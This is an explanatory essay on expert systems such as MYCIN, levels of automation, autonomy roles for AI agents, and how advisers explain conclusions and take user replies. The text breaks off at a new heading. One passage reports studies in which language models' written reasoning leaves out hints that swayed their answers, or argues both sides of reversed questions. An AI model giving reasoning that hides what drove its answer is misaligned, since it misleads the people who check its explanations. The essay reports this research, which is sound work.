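# Expert systems in dialogue with human decision-makers, and when to let them act under preset criteria

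## What is an expert system, and what lies between advising and acting?

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a specialised field at about the level of a trained human, explains them in ordinary language and answers questions about them. Researchers built the early ones from if-then rules, including MYCIN, a well-known Stanford program of the 1970s that gave advice on bacterial infections. Today people bring the same kinds of question to large language models, AI systems that have learned to read and write ordinary language from large amounts of text. A language model used this way also counts as an expert system, although it works very differently inside.

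An expert system's conclusion has no effect until someone or something acts on it. Usually that is the decision-maker, the human with the authority to choose the action, and the system's conclusion or recommendation is then advice. Even an attentive decision-maker can follow advice that is wrong, which is over-reliance, or reject advice that is right, which is under-reliance.

Instead of only taking a system's advice, a decision-maker can delegate to it, authorising it in advance to act without a human decision in each case. Delegation normally comes with preset criteria, which are the conditions under which the system may act. A bank that lets a program block any card payment above a certain risk score has delegated the blocking, and the score is the criterion. Several other arrangements lie between plain advice and full delegation, and engineers have been trying to rank them since the 1970s.

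### The parts of an expert system

The classic design keeps what the program knows apart from how it reasons. The knowledge base holds the rules, which engineers write down after long interviews with specialists. Here is an invented one for an anaesthetist:

> IF the patient's brain-activity index is below 40, AND the blood pressure has fallen, AND the surgeon reports no unusual bleeding, THEN the dose of the sleeping drug is probably too high.

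The inference engine applies such rules to a case. It contains nothing specific to anaesthesia, so in principle the same engine could run on rules about tax. Engines commonly work backwards from a possible conclusion, such as "the dose is too high". The engine finds the rules that end in that conclusion and checks their conditions one after another. It may read the brain-activity index directly from a monitor. If no instrument can supply a condition, the engine looks for another rule that would establish it. If there is none, it prompts the user, for example to enter whether the surgeon has reported any unusual bleeding.

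That question belongs to the third part, the user dialogue, through which the program collects facts, gives its conclusion and explains it. Explanation is fairly easy in this design because the program records the rules it used, and each rule is a readable sentence. A specialist who thinks a rule is mistaken can rewrite it without changing the others. A clear weakness is that the program has no answer where nobody wrote a rule, and it may not even detect that the case is unusual.

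Like an expert system, a language model takes a description of a case, offers a conclusion, gives reasons and answers follow-up questions. But it has no list of rules that people can read. Its knowledge is spread over billions of numbers set during training, so a specialist who notices an error about blood pressure cannot find the one number that encodes it and correct it. The model generates its explanation in the same way as its conclusion, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached that conclusion. The model can also answer the same question differently on different days. However, it covers an enormous range of subjects and can handle descriptions that no engineer foresaw.

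An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test such systems, found that use of the term varies a good deal. It compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which is based on the model directing its own processes and use of tools. OpenAI's definition includes independence, so a program that checked with its user before every step would barely qualify. It is more useful to settle first what the program can do, and to ask separately how much of that it may do on its own.

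### Four steps in a decision

"Automated" is too broad a word for that second question, because a machine can take over some parts of a decision and leave others to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided these parts into four classes: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each one to a different degree.

In general anaesthesia, people and machines do different steps. The anaesthetist has to keep a patient unconscious, free of pain and still, usually with a different drug for each. Monitors do most of the first step, gathering information, by measuring the pulse, blood pressure and often brain activity. Some hospitals add an advisory display, like those GE Healthcare and Dräger sell, which helps with analysis by estimating from the doses so far how much of each drug is in the patient's body and how the drugs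 are strengthening one another. The anaesthetist still picks the dose and sets the pump.

Automation does not have to follow the steps in order, either. With some pumps, the anaesthetist chooses a target concentration, and the pump works out the flow and keeps adjusting it to hold that target. This automates only the carrying out of the decision. Engineers have also built closed-loop systems, in which a computer reads the monitors, calculates doses of all three drugs and drives three pumps. Such a system automates all four steps for the drugs, but has no part in deciding whether the operation should go on.

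Parasuraman and his co-authors warned that automation also changes what people do and can impose new demands for coordination. In the closed loop, for example, an anaesthetist who no longer sets the pumps has the new task of keeping track of how the computer is adjusting them.

### The ten levels

The best-known attempt to describe how far a machine has taken over is older than the four steps. It appears in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), in which Sheridan and Verplank reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They noted that fully independent robots for such work did not exist. They wanted some of the benefit of automation without waiting for full automation, and they laid out the possibilities in a table of ten levels.

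Most people who cite the table have seen a short version of it. The original ran to three pages, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, where they reprint the short version. The middle column below paraphrases that version, and the last column adds what happens at each level if the human does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
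|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action after the delay |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Action |
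| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | Action |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Action |

Advice turns into action at levels 4 to 7. Suppose the anaesthetist's system has concluded that the sleeping drug is running too fast.

At level 4 the system still only advises. It suggests on screen that the anaesthetist lower the pump's rate by a tenth. The anaesthetist may agree, disagree or choose another figure, and makes any change to the pump by hand.

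At level 5 the same line has a button under it, and pressing the button changes the pump. This is called approval, because the system acts only after a human says yes. Approving takes one press, whereas at level 4 the anaesthetist has to form an intention and carry it out, which gives them some chance of noticing that the figure looks odd. When requests come one after another, people tend to look less closely at each, which is known as approval fatigue. Once approval has become a reflex, it lets through whatever level 7 would have let through, while leaving a record that a human consented.

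At level 6 the human has a veto, meaning the system acts unless someone stops it in time. The screen shows a thirty-second countdown, after which the rate falls unless someone has pressed "stop". The screen may look almost the same as at level 5, but not responding now lets the change go ahead. If the anaesthetist is busy with the patient's airway and never looks up, the level 5 pump carries on at the old rate and the level 6 pump slows down. Which default is safer depends on whether a wrong change or a missed change would do more harm, and on how disruptive it would be to interrupt the anaesthetist. The length of the countdown also matters a lot. Thirty seconds is plenty for someone watching the screen, but someone who has left the room can't use the veto, so level 6 then works like level 7 with a delay.

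At level 7 the pump slows down, and the anaesthetist learns of it afterwards from a message. The anaesthetist can no longer prevent the action, only respond to it. That may be tolerable for a flow rate, since the anaesthetist can turn it up again. It is harder to accept for an injection, because nobody can take the drug back out of the vein.

One common arrangement combines levels. A hospital might let the system lower the rate by up to a tenth by itself and require it to call the anaesthetist for anything larger. This call is an escalation, which means the system hands a case to a human because the preset criteria are not met or because its confidence is low. The pump works at level 7 within the limit and at level 4 or 5 beyond it. Its safety depends mostly on the rule for moving between levels.

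### Five roles for the user

The ten levels describe one action at a time, but AI agents carry out long jobs made of hundreds of small actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a scale for these agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, based on the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to run without the user's involvement, and they name five roles the user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

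They hold everything else constant to show that the role is a matter of design. The same model uses the same tools on the same computer, and the user always asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

When the user acts as operator, they plan the work and do most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code. When the user acts as collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two split the tasks. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. If the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth getting. The user can also take over the agent's tasks at any time.

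A user in the consultant role can comment, pause the work and request changes, but can no longer take control. The agent makes the plan and carries it out, stopping to ask which areas deserve more depth and whether its references look sound. If the user is an approver, the agent contacts them only when it needs approval or meets something it cannot resolve alone, such as a login page, a missing access key or the format of the final report. The approver can list beforehand which kinds of action need approval. An observer can read the activity log and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

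The role names can mislead readers who know Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, where level 5 requires human approval before every action. The approver described by Feng and colleagues approves only a short list of actions and delegates the rest, including decisions about which datasets to trust and which inaccessible articles to ignore. In the terms above, this is delegation under preset criteria, with approval for some actions and escalation when the agent gets stuck. The role rightly ranks fourth out of five, close to the top. None of the five roles is built around a timed veto.

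The five roles establish that ability and permission are separate settings. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each move, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which in practice grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. They also warn against inferring danger from an agent's level of autonomy. An agent that can earn money entirely on its own sits a level above one that needs a single click of approval, but the two pose similar risks because the click is so easy to get.

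Users may not know which role they are in. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own part was, and some misjudged when they needed to take over. A user who wrongly believes that the agent will ask before acting thinks he is an approver when he is only an observer.

### What is wrong with levels

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have criticized scales like these for years. Johnson and colleagues make the fullest case, arguing that a scale of levels measures how independent the machine is, when the success of joint work depends on what the human and the machine need from each other.

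They illustrate this by breaking a version of level 6 into steps. Before approving an action, the human needs to know what the action is, the reasoning behind it and some measure of confidence. The computer then needs the approval and any constraints the human wants to place on the action. Afterwards, the human needs to know how the action is going and what has changed in the surroundings. The level number doesn't describe any of this information. One level 5 system can present only an "OK?" prompt while another also presents its reasoning and uncertainty, and a human using the first lacks the information needed to decide.

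Johnson and his co-authors also deny that the levels form an order. On the scale, a program that only lists options ranks below one that picks an option. But if the program filters the list and the human has no other way to learn what was removed, the program has made most of the decision despite its low level. Refining the scale would not remove this objection, which applies directly to expert systems because a doctor who sees three possible diagnoses seldom knows what the fourth would have been.

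Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long written on interface design, puts automation and human control on separate axes instead of a ladder where more of one means less of the other. He argues that a good design can score high on both. A modern camera sets its own focus and exposure, while the photographer chooses the picture and can override either setting. A single action still involves a trade-off, because the pump either waits for approval or acts without it. Shneiderman's point holds for whole tasks, where a designer can automate some steps completely and leave others completely to the human.

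The word "autonomy" also has two meanings. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their controllers allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have been so expensive. It is more dangerous to give a machine freedom to act in situations beyond its competence. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by what the designers intend, but their proposed test measures self-sufficiency, because it assigns a level based on the least human help an agent needs to pass a set of tasks.

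A task force of the US Defense Science Board, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, advised the Department of Defense to abandon its debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. The task force thought that attempts to turn the ideas of the 1970s into a development plan had been unproductive. A mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and the division of work between human and computer can differ for each function and change during the mission.

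A level of automation also doesn't specify who is responsible for the result. David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, included this among the criticisms he collected for a special journal issue, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that a person is always responsible, since only people bear responsibility and only people decide what authority a machine gets. That is right, but it doesn't identify which person, and there may be several candidates when a system acts because nobody vetoed it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, doubt that levels predict how well people and machines will perform together. Wickens (2017) defends the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argues that adjusting the model can address some of Kaber's concerns about using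 it in design.

Sheridan replies that the critics, and many of the admirers, have misunderstood the scale's purpose. The title of the 1978 table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and he later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. Canellas and Haga (2020) report his more recent statement that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". On this reading, the table laid out design options, and others were wrong to apply it to whole vehicles and whole missions.

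The reply answers the Defense Science Board's complaint, which is about that kind of stretching, but its account of the history is a little generous. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, offered their model in 2000 as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated", which sounds much like a design method. Three years later the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, printed a list of levels from high to low. The reply also doesn't address objections to individual levels. At level 3, filtering the list of options can still determine the decision. Johnson and colleagues noticed that at level 6 the computer informs the human in time to stop it, but the functions listed for that level include no way to stop it.

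## How does an expert system state and explain a conclusion?

Johnson and colleagues argued that a human needs the reasoning behind an action and some measure of confidence in it before approving it. MYCIN's designers tried to supply both. The program advised physicians on antibiotics for patients with bacteremia, a bacterial infection of the blood, or meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Its last version had about 500 rules, which programmers wrote in LISP from 60 standard components. Each component had a fill-in-the-blank English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence, including rules that specialists had just added.

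### Reasoning backwards, with WHY and HOW

A sample consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, starts with the goal of identifying an organism grown from a patient's blood. The program collects the rules that could identify it and tries them in turn. One rule would identify the organism as Neisseria if it were round, but the organism is rod-shaped, so the rule fails. Rule 3 can identify the organism once the program has its category, or broad family. Nobody has entered the category, so the program makes finding it a subgoal.

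Rule 37 can supply the category. It concludes that the organism probably belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, if three laboratory conditions hold and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. The laboratory conditions already hold, but no rule can establish whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, so the program asks the physician in question 15.

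Instead of answering MYCIN's question, the physician can type WHY. MYCIN then displays the goal one level up, the organism's category, and the rule that connects it to the question. It lists the three conditions it has established separately from the one still open. A second WHY goes up another level and shows that rule 3 needs the category to identify the organism.

HOW goes down the chain of reasoning. One of the laboratory conditions is that the organism can live both with and without oxygen. If a physician types HOW and the number of that condition, the system replies that rule 27 established it with a certainty of 0.8. If the physician types HOW for another condition, the result of a staining test, the system replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

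MYCIN answers these commands from a record called the history tree, which it keeps during the consultation. Each point in the tree is a goal, stored with the rules the program tried for it, whether each rule succeeded, and why any failed. WHY reads one step up the tree, and HOW reads one step down. After the consultation, the physician can also ask questions in ordinary English, such as why the program ruled out streptococcus. The program then looks for whatever blocked the rules that would have concluded streptococcus.

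The explanation feature began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP so that he could find errors. At their weekly meetings, his colleagues realised that an English version would help physicians too. Randall Davis later replaced the command with WHY and HOW. The group's later survey of 200 physicians largely supported its view that explanations would be useful to them, as good explanation was rated the most important requirement for a consultation program.

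These answers come from the history tree, so a physician who mistyped the result of the staining test can find the mistake by asking HOW. But the answers are only as informative as the rules, and this turned out to be a serious limitation.

### What the certainty number means

Most of MYCIN's rules gave tentative conclusions. The specialists who supplied the rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", which the programmers turned into certainty factors, numbers from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), with 0 meaning no evidence either way.

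Suppose a rule of strength 0.7 supports the conclusion that the organism is E. coli, and the program holds the rule's three premises at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. All the premises have to be true, so the program takes the weakest and multiplies:

> 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Now a second rule contributes 0.4 in favour of E. coli. The program doesn't simply add it, since two strong rules could then push the total above 1. It applies the 0.4 to the gap that remains between 0.56 and certainty, which is 0.44:

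> 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736

Two positive factors X and Y combine to X + Y(1 − X), in either order. When one factor is positive and the other negative, the program adds them and divides by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. A third rule at -0.5 would therefore bring the conclusion down to 0.236 / 0.5, or 0.472. An older version subtracted the combined evidence against a conclusion from the combined evidence for it. Under that formula, eight or nine supporting rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one contrary rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold under which the program treated a condition as not established. The programmers changed the formula because of cases like this.

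By the original definition, a positive certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, so 0.736 does not mean a 73.6% chance that the patient has E. coli. In an example from Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, which removes half of the doubt and scores 0.5. The same evidence raises the probability of a second hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8, which removes three quarters of the doubt and scores 0.75. The second hypothesis gets the higher score although it is still less probable than the first.

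The numbers also mixed likelihood with importance. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account of how the scheme developed, mentions the rule about Pseudomonas in burned patients. Other organisms can infect burns, but Pseudomonas is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so rules gave it extra weight to make sure that treatment covered it. This was medically sensible, but a physician who saw a high number could not tell whether the organism was likely or merely dangerous.

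The way the rules were written could also change the total. If any one of three findings supports a conclusion at 0.4, a single rule joining them with "or" gives 0.4 even when all three are present, while three separate rules give 0.784. The higher figure is right only if each finding adds something new, and the program has no way to check that.

In practice these faults did less harm than one might expect. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in five cases and the recommended treatment changed in one. When they allowed only 0, 1/2 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One antibiotic often covers several organisms, so the recommended treatment could stay the same despite considerable error in the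 diagnosis. Adams thought the scheme would do worse in fields with longer chains of reasoning, and the ten cases don't contradict this.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) proves that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them, and proposes a new definition that fits the formulas. Shortliffe, who had helped to invent certainty factors, later joined Heckerman in recommending belief networks as a replacement, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. Belief networks resemble the old rules but rest on probability theory.

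### What the trace leaves out

William Clancey discovered the limits of MYCIN's explanations through GUIDON, a program he built to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. The students needed reasons, which the rules mostly lacked.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. MYCIN can display the rule when someone types WHY, but it can't explain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. The program doesn't need that information to give the right advice, so nobody had put it in.

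A physician may need the missing reason just as much as a student does. If tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a child's life, stained teeth would be acceptable, but a physician who sees only the rule can't tell whether it prevents stained teeth or a fatal reaction. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) points out that experts can break a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification.

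Clancey's other complaint is about the order of the questions. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only when someone had entered the rules. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because the rule mentioning alcoholism was number 535 and the one mentioning steroids was 543. A student could reasonably but mistakenly suppose that good diagnosticians think of alcoholism first.

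The order of the conditions inside a rule, however, often did follow a plan the author had in mind. The steroid rule first establishes that the patient has meningitis and then whether it is bacterial, which is a sensible way to narrow a diagnosis. The program follows this plan but contains no description of it, so WHY can't recover it.

The right amount of justification to add is not obvious. When Clancey's group asked physicians to defend rules they followed every day, the physicians often answered slowly and tentatively, and sometimes could not answer. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the chemistry of molecular bonds, a level of detail almost nobody wants. Clancey concludes that an explanation satisfies people when it connects the rule to something they already understand, such as harm to the body.

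He also points out that a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited the explanation, but it remained a useful memory aid.

### Adding causes and reasons

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, tried to fit the amount of explanation to the user. Their prototype stores chains of causes and gives each concept a complexity rating. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program then mentions the concepts whose complexity falls between the user's level and a somewhat higher limit, and connects the chain across any it skips. Each concept also has an importance rating, so a key idea can appear even if its complexity is outside that range.

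In their example, the user wants to know how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. At expertise level 3, the program explains that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds that bone breaks down and calcium rises in the urine. If the user moves to level 7 and asks about the bone, the program names the cells that break it down and the chemical signal that activates them. All these answers come from one stored chain.

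This works well for a neat chain like the kidney stone example, but the builders had to assign every complexity rating by hand, and a single expertise score can't describe a heart specialist who has forgotten most of what she learned about hormones. Wallis and Shortliffe recognised these problems and suggested a user model that would cover subjects separately and correct itself, but they did not build it.

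William Swartout worked on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. The old version could give a physician a true answer that explained almost nothing. When it asked for the patient's calcium level and the physician typed "why?", it replied that it was beginning therapy, that this included checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

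*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) traces the problem to how people write software. The programmer uses knowledge of why high calcium matters to write the instructions, but leaves that knowledge out of the program. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to a recipe, which a cook can follow successfully without learning what the baking powder does.

To solve this, he had a second program, XPLAIN, write the digitalis adviser and record its design decisions. XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. One contains facts about causes, such as that high calcium and digitalis both make parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance. The other contains general principles of treatment, such as that the dose of a drug should be lower if the patient has a finding that can cause the same danger as too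 much of the drug.

XPLAIN searches the facts for everything that fits the principle. It finds high calcium and low potassium, and adds a step for each to the adviser. When the adviser later asks about potassium and the physician types "why?", the system prints the principle behind that step with the matching facts filled in. The physician learns that low potassium and digitalis can cause the same heart disturbance, so the program will reduce the dose if potassium is low. The explanation for the next question, about calcium, is shorter and refers back to the one for potassium.

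This answers Clancey's complaint about missing reasons more fully than adding notes to the rules would, since the reason given is the one that produced the step. It also takes a lot of work, because someone has to write down the causal facts and the principles in a form a program can use. Swartout rebuilt only major portions of the digitalis adviser this way. A false statement among the causal facts would produce both a bad instruction and a convincing justification for it.

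### Explanations from language models

A language model produces explanations like XPLAIN's without being specially designed to. A current model can explain why a patient's calcium matters before a dose of digitalis by describing the effect on the heart, and it can rewrite the explanation for a student or a cardiologist. But it has no history tree, and its explanation is newly generated text that can be medically correct and still omit whatever led the model to its conclusion.

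Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a more promising explanation than one requested afterwards, because the model uses it when producing the answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

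A planted hint is rather artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead used ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model looks poor on the hint test and excellent on this one because the tests detect different faults, and a model that never contradicts itself may still leave out an influence on its answer.

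Evidence also suggests that written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do without it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with clues that took substantial reasoning to use, and the models almost always wrote that reasoning out. This is encouraging for long calculations, but less so for a leading remark in a patient's notes, which can influence a model's answer without any such reasoning.

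Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages do not describe current ones, but the difference from MYCIN remains. A physician can read MYCIN's trace as a log of what happened, but does better to treat a model's explanation as an argument to check against medical knowledge and the patient's chart. Changing a fact and running the case again is a more reliable way to find out whether that fact influenced the conclusion than asking the model.

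### Putting confidence into words

MYCIN printed its certainty as a phrase and a number, such as "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". Its builders disagreed about how exact the numbers should be. In a 1976 message reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Jan Aikins worried that strict definitions might lead physicians elsewhere to reject the program because they would have chosen different values. But each phrase consistently went with roughly the same range of numbers. When a language model writes "probably" or "it is likely that", no table connects the phrase to a number, so readers have to judge from the tone how certain the claim is.

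People tend to overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its explanations. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to test questions with explanations and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates were too high when they read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, although the answers were no more accurate. This result and Chen and colleagues' finding about longer reasoning are good reasons not to assume that a detailed explanation is a careful one.

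The wording a system uses to express doubt also affects how people respond to its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a simulated AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

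A model needs to express doubt where it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedged every answer, people would distrust the right answers along with the wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of each answer to the probability that the model had assigned to it. People then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This probability is easy to obtain for a multiple-choice question, but much harder to define for a page of advice about a patient, where some sentences may be certain and others guesses.

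## What must the human be able to say back?

A physician using MYCIN could interrupt its questions with WHY or HOW, but the program still decided what to talk about. Yet Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, recalls that SCHOLAR, a program in which either side could lead, inspired Shortliffe to write MYCIN's consultation dialogue. SCHOLAR, which Jaime Carbonell described in 1970, taught students the geography of South America. It stored its facts as a network of linked concepts and used that network both to make up questions and to answer the student's own. Under this arrangement, which researchers call mixed initiative, a student asked about one country could ignore the question and ask about another.

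MYCIN led nearly all of the dialogue with the physician. Clancey reprints part of a consultation in which questions 32 to 39 cover brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two diseases of the throat and ear, removal of the spleen, and burns. The physician answers no six times and yes twice. Even if the physician had thought from the start that the burns were the important fact, the program would not have asked about them until question 39.

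There is a good reason for a program to ask many of the questions. Moerdler (1987), in *A Survey of Interfaces to Data Base and Expert Systems*, points out that a database only has to fetch what the user requests, while an expert system must gather the facts it needs to solve the user's problem. Physicians using MYCIN did not know which facts its rules required, so it made sense for the program to ask for them.

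Problems arise when users propose ideas of their own. In one session with GUIDON, the teaching program built on MYCIN's rules, a student suggested that the infection might be Neisseria, citing the patient's age, 34. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for Neisseria, yet one of MYCIN's rules linked Neisseria to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not applied that rule because some of its other conditions were still unknown, and GUIDON could compare the student's idea only with conclusions MYCIN had already reached. The student had made a reasonable guess from partial information, as physicians do, but GUIDON had no way to evaluate such guesses.

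### What callers asked a financial adviser

In *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982) studied how people seek advice from human experts. They used transcripts of a radio phone-in show on which callers asked an expert about their money, and concluded that these conversations are best understood as negotiations.

Both the problem and the solution are open to negotiation. Suppose a caller asks where to invest some savings, and the expert thinks the caller should pay off a loan first. They have to agree on which question to answer before any answer is useful. If the expert then recommends a fund, the caller may object that it ties up the money for too long, or ask about another investment a friend mentioned. MYCIN's dialogue did not allow most of this. Pollack and colleagues argued that an expert system must let the user direct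 the conversation, and must consider the user's goals and expectations both when interpreting remarks and when replying.

Transcripts from one radio show show that people seeking advice expect to negotiate, and that they have to behave unnaturally when a program prevents it. The transcripts can't establish that negotiation leads to better decisions.

How much the user should lead probably depends on their experience. Smith and Gordon (1997) analysed 141 spoken conversations with the Circuit Fix-It Shop, a program that helped people repair an electronic circuit. The program took more of the initiative in some conversations than in others. They concluded that such a system has to be able to adjust how much it leads to suit the user's experience. A beginner needs to be told which wire to check next, but an experienced user who has already checked it should be able to say so without waiting to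 be asked.

### The replies an adviser has to handle

Pollack's co-author Bonnie Webber later described in more detail what a user needs to be able to say. In *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, Finin, Joshi and Webber (1986) start from the claim that a responsible person won't accept advice without being able to ask what it means, check that they have understood it, hear the reasons for it, and change the description of the problem. In one of their examples, a married taxpayer learns that he must file as a single person. He asks why, and the adviser explains that he was not yet married in the tax year. He may then want to know what would have happened if he had put off the wedding until January.

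The most basic requirement is a shared vocabulary. In one example, an adviser tells a house buyer to include an "engineering inspection clause" in the agreement of sale, and the buyer asks what that is. The adviser explains that it lets an engineer look for anything wrong with the house, and that the seller must then pay for repairs above a set amount or let the buyer withdraw. This definition works because it starts from the buyer's purpose. Finin and colleagues make the same point about stainless steel. Someone choosing a kitchen knife needs to hear that the steel doesn't keep a very sharp edge, while someone choosing a pan needs to hear that it conducts heat badly.

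Typing WHY doesn't help much when the user doesn't understand a term. If a tax program prompts for the user's filing status and the user types WHY, the program displays a message that it needs the status to work out the number of exemptions, but this doesn't tell the user what "head of household" means.

The system can misunderstand the user's words too. Finin and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a patient reports bleeding and diarrhoea. When the physician asks the patient what he means by diarrhoea, he replies that it wasn't diarrhoea. He had felt gassy and passed something that may have been mucus. A program that accepted the word without asking would have recorded a symptom the patient didn't have.

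Paraphrasing catches misunderstandings that neither side has noticed. For example, a user asks a library program for a report that Finin published in 1984, and then asks what reports it has by Joshi. The program restates the second request as a search for reports by Joshi published in 1984. If the user wanted reports from any year, they can correct the search before the program runs it. Users also need to paraphrase what they hear. When a financial expert says he wouldn't object to a client going back into an investment for six more months, the client asks whether that means rolling it over, and the expert says yes.

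A literal answer may leave a false belief in place. If someone asks which French majors failed a course last term, the answer "none" implies that there were French majors taking it. A better program replies that it has no record of any French majors. In a case closer to expert advice, a program asks about liquid assets (money the user can get at quickly), and the user mentions a $5,000 money market certificate. The program explains that money in a certificate is tied up for several years and asks whether the user means a money market account.

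Other answers give the user a new false belief. For example, a job-seeker asks about the salary for a post, and the program truthfully replies that there isn't one. The job-seeker rejects the post as unpaid, although it pays a 20% commission on sales. To prevent this, the program has to anticipate what people usually conclude from "no salary" and mention the commission without being asked.

The last function is changing a question the user can't answer. Suppose a program asks whether the user has had a tetanus injection in the past two years, and the user doesn't remember. Instead of recording "unknown", the program asks whether an animal has bitten them in that time, whether they were treated, and whether the treatment included an injection. If the user says yes to all three, the injection was probably for tetanus. Finin and colleagues list other reasons for an "I don't know". The user may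 not understand the question, may not have the laboratory result yet, or may think the question irrelevant and want the program to try another line of reasoning. Each reason calls for a different response, but MYCIN's users could express them all only as "unknown".

When Finin and colleagues wrote, these functions existed mostly as separate prototypes, many of which worked with databases rather than expert systems. The program that corrected users' mistakes about investments could compose a good correction but could not detect the mistakes on its own. Researchers also assumed, for convenience, that the system was right whenever it and the user disagreed, though Finin and colleagues admitted that the user might be right.

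### Letting the human propose the plan

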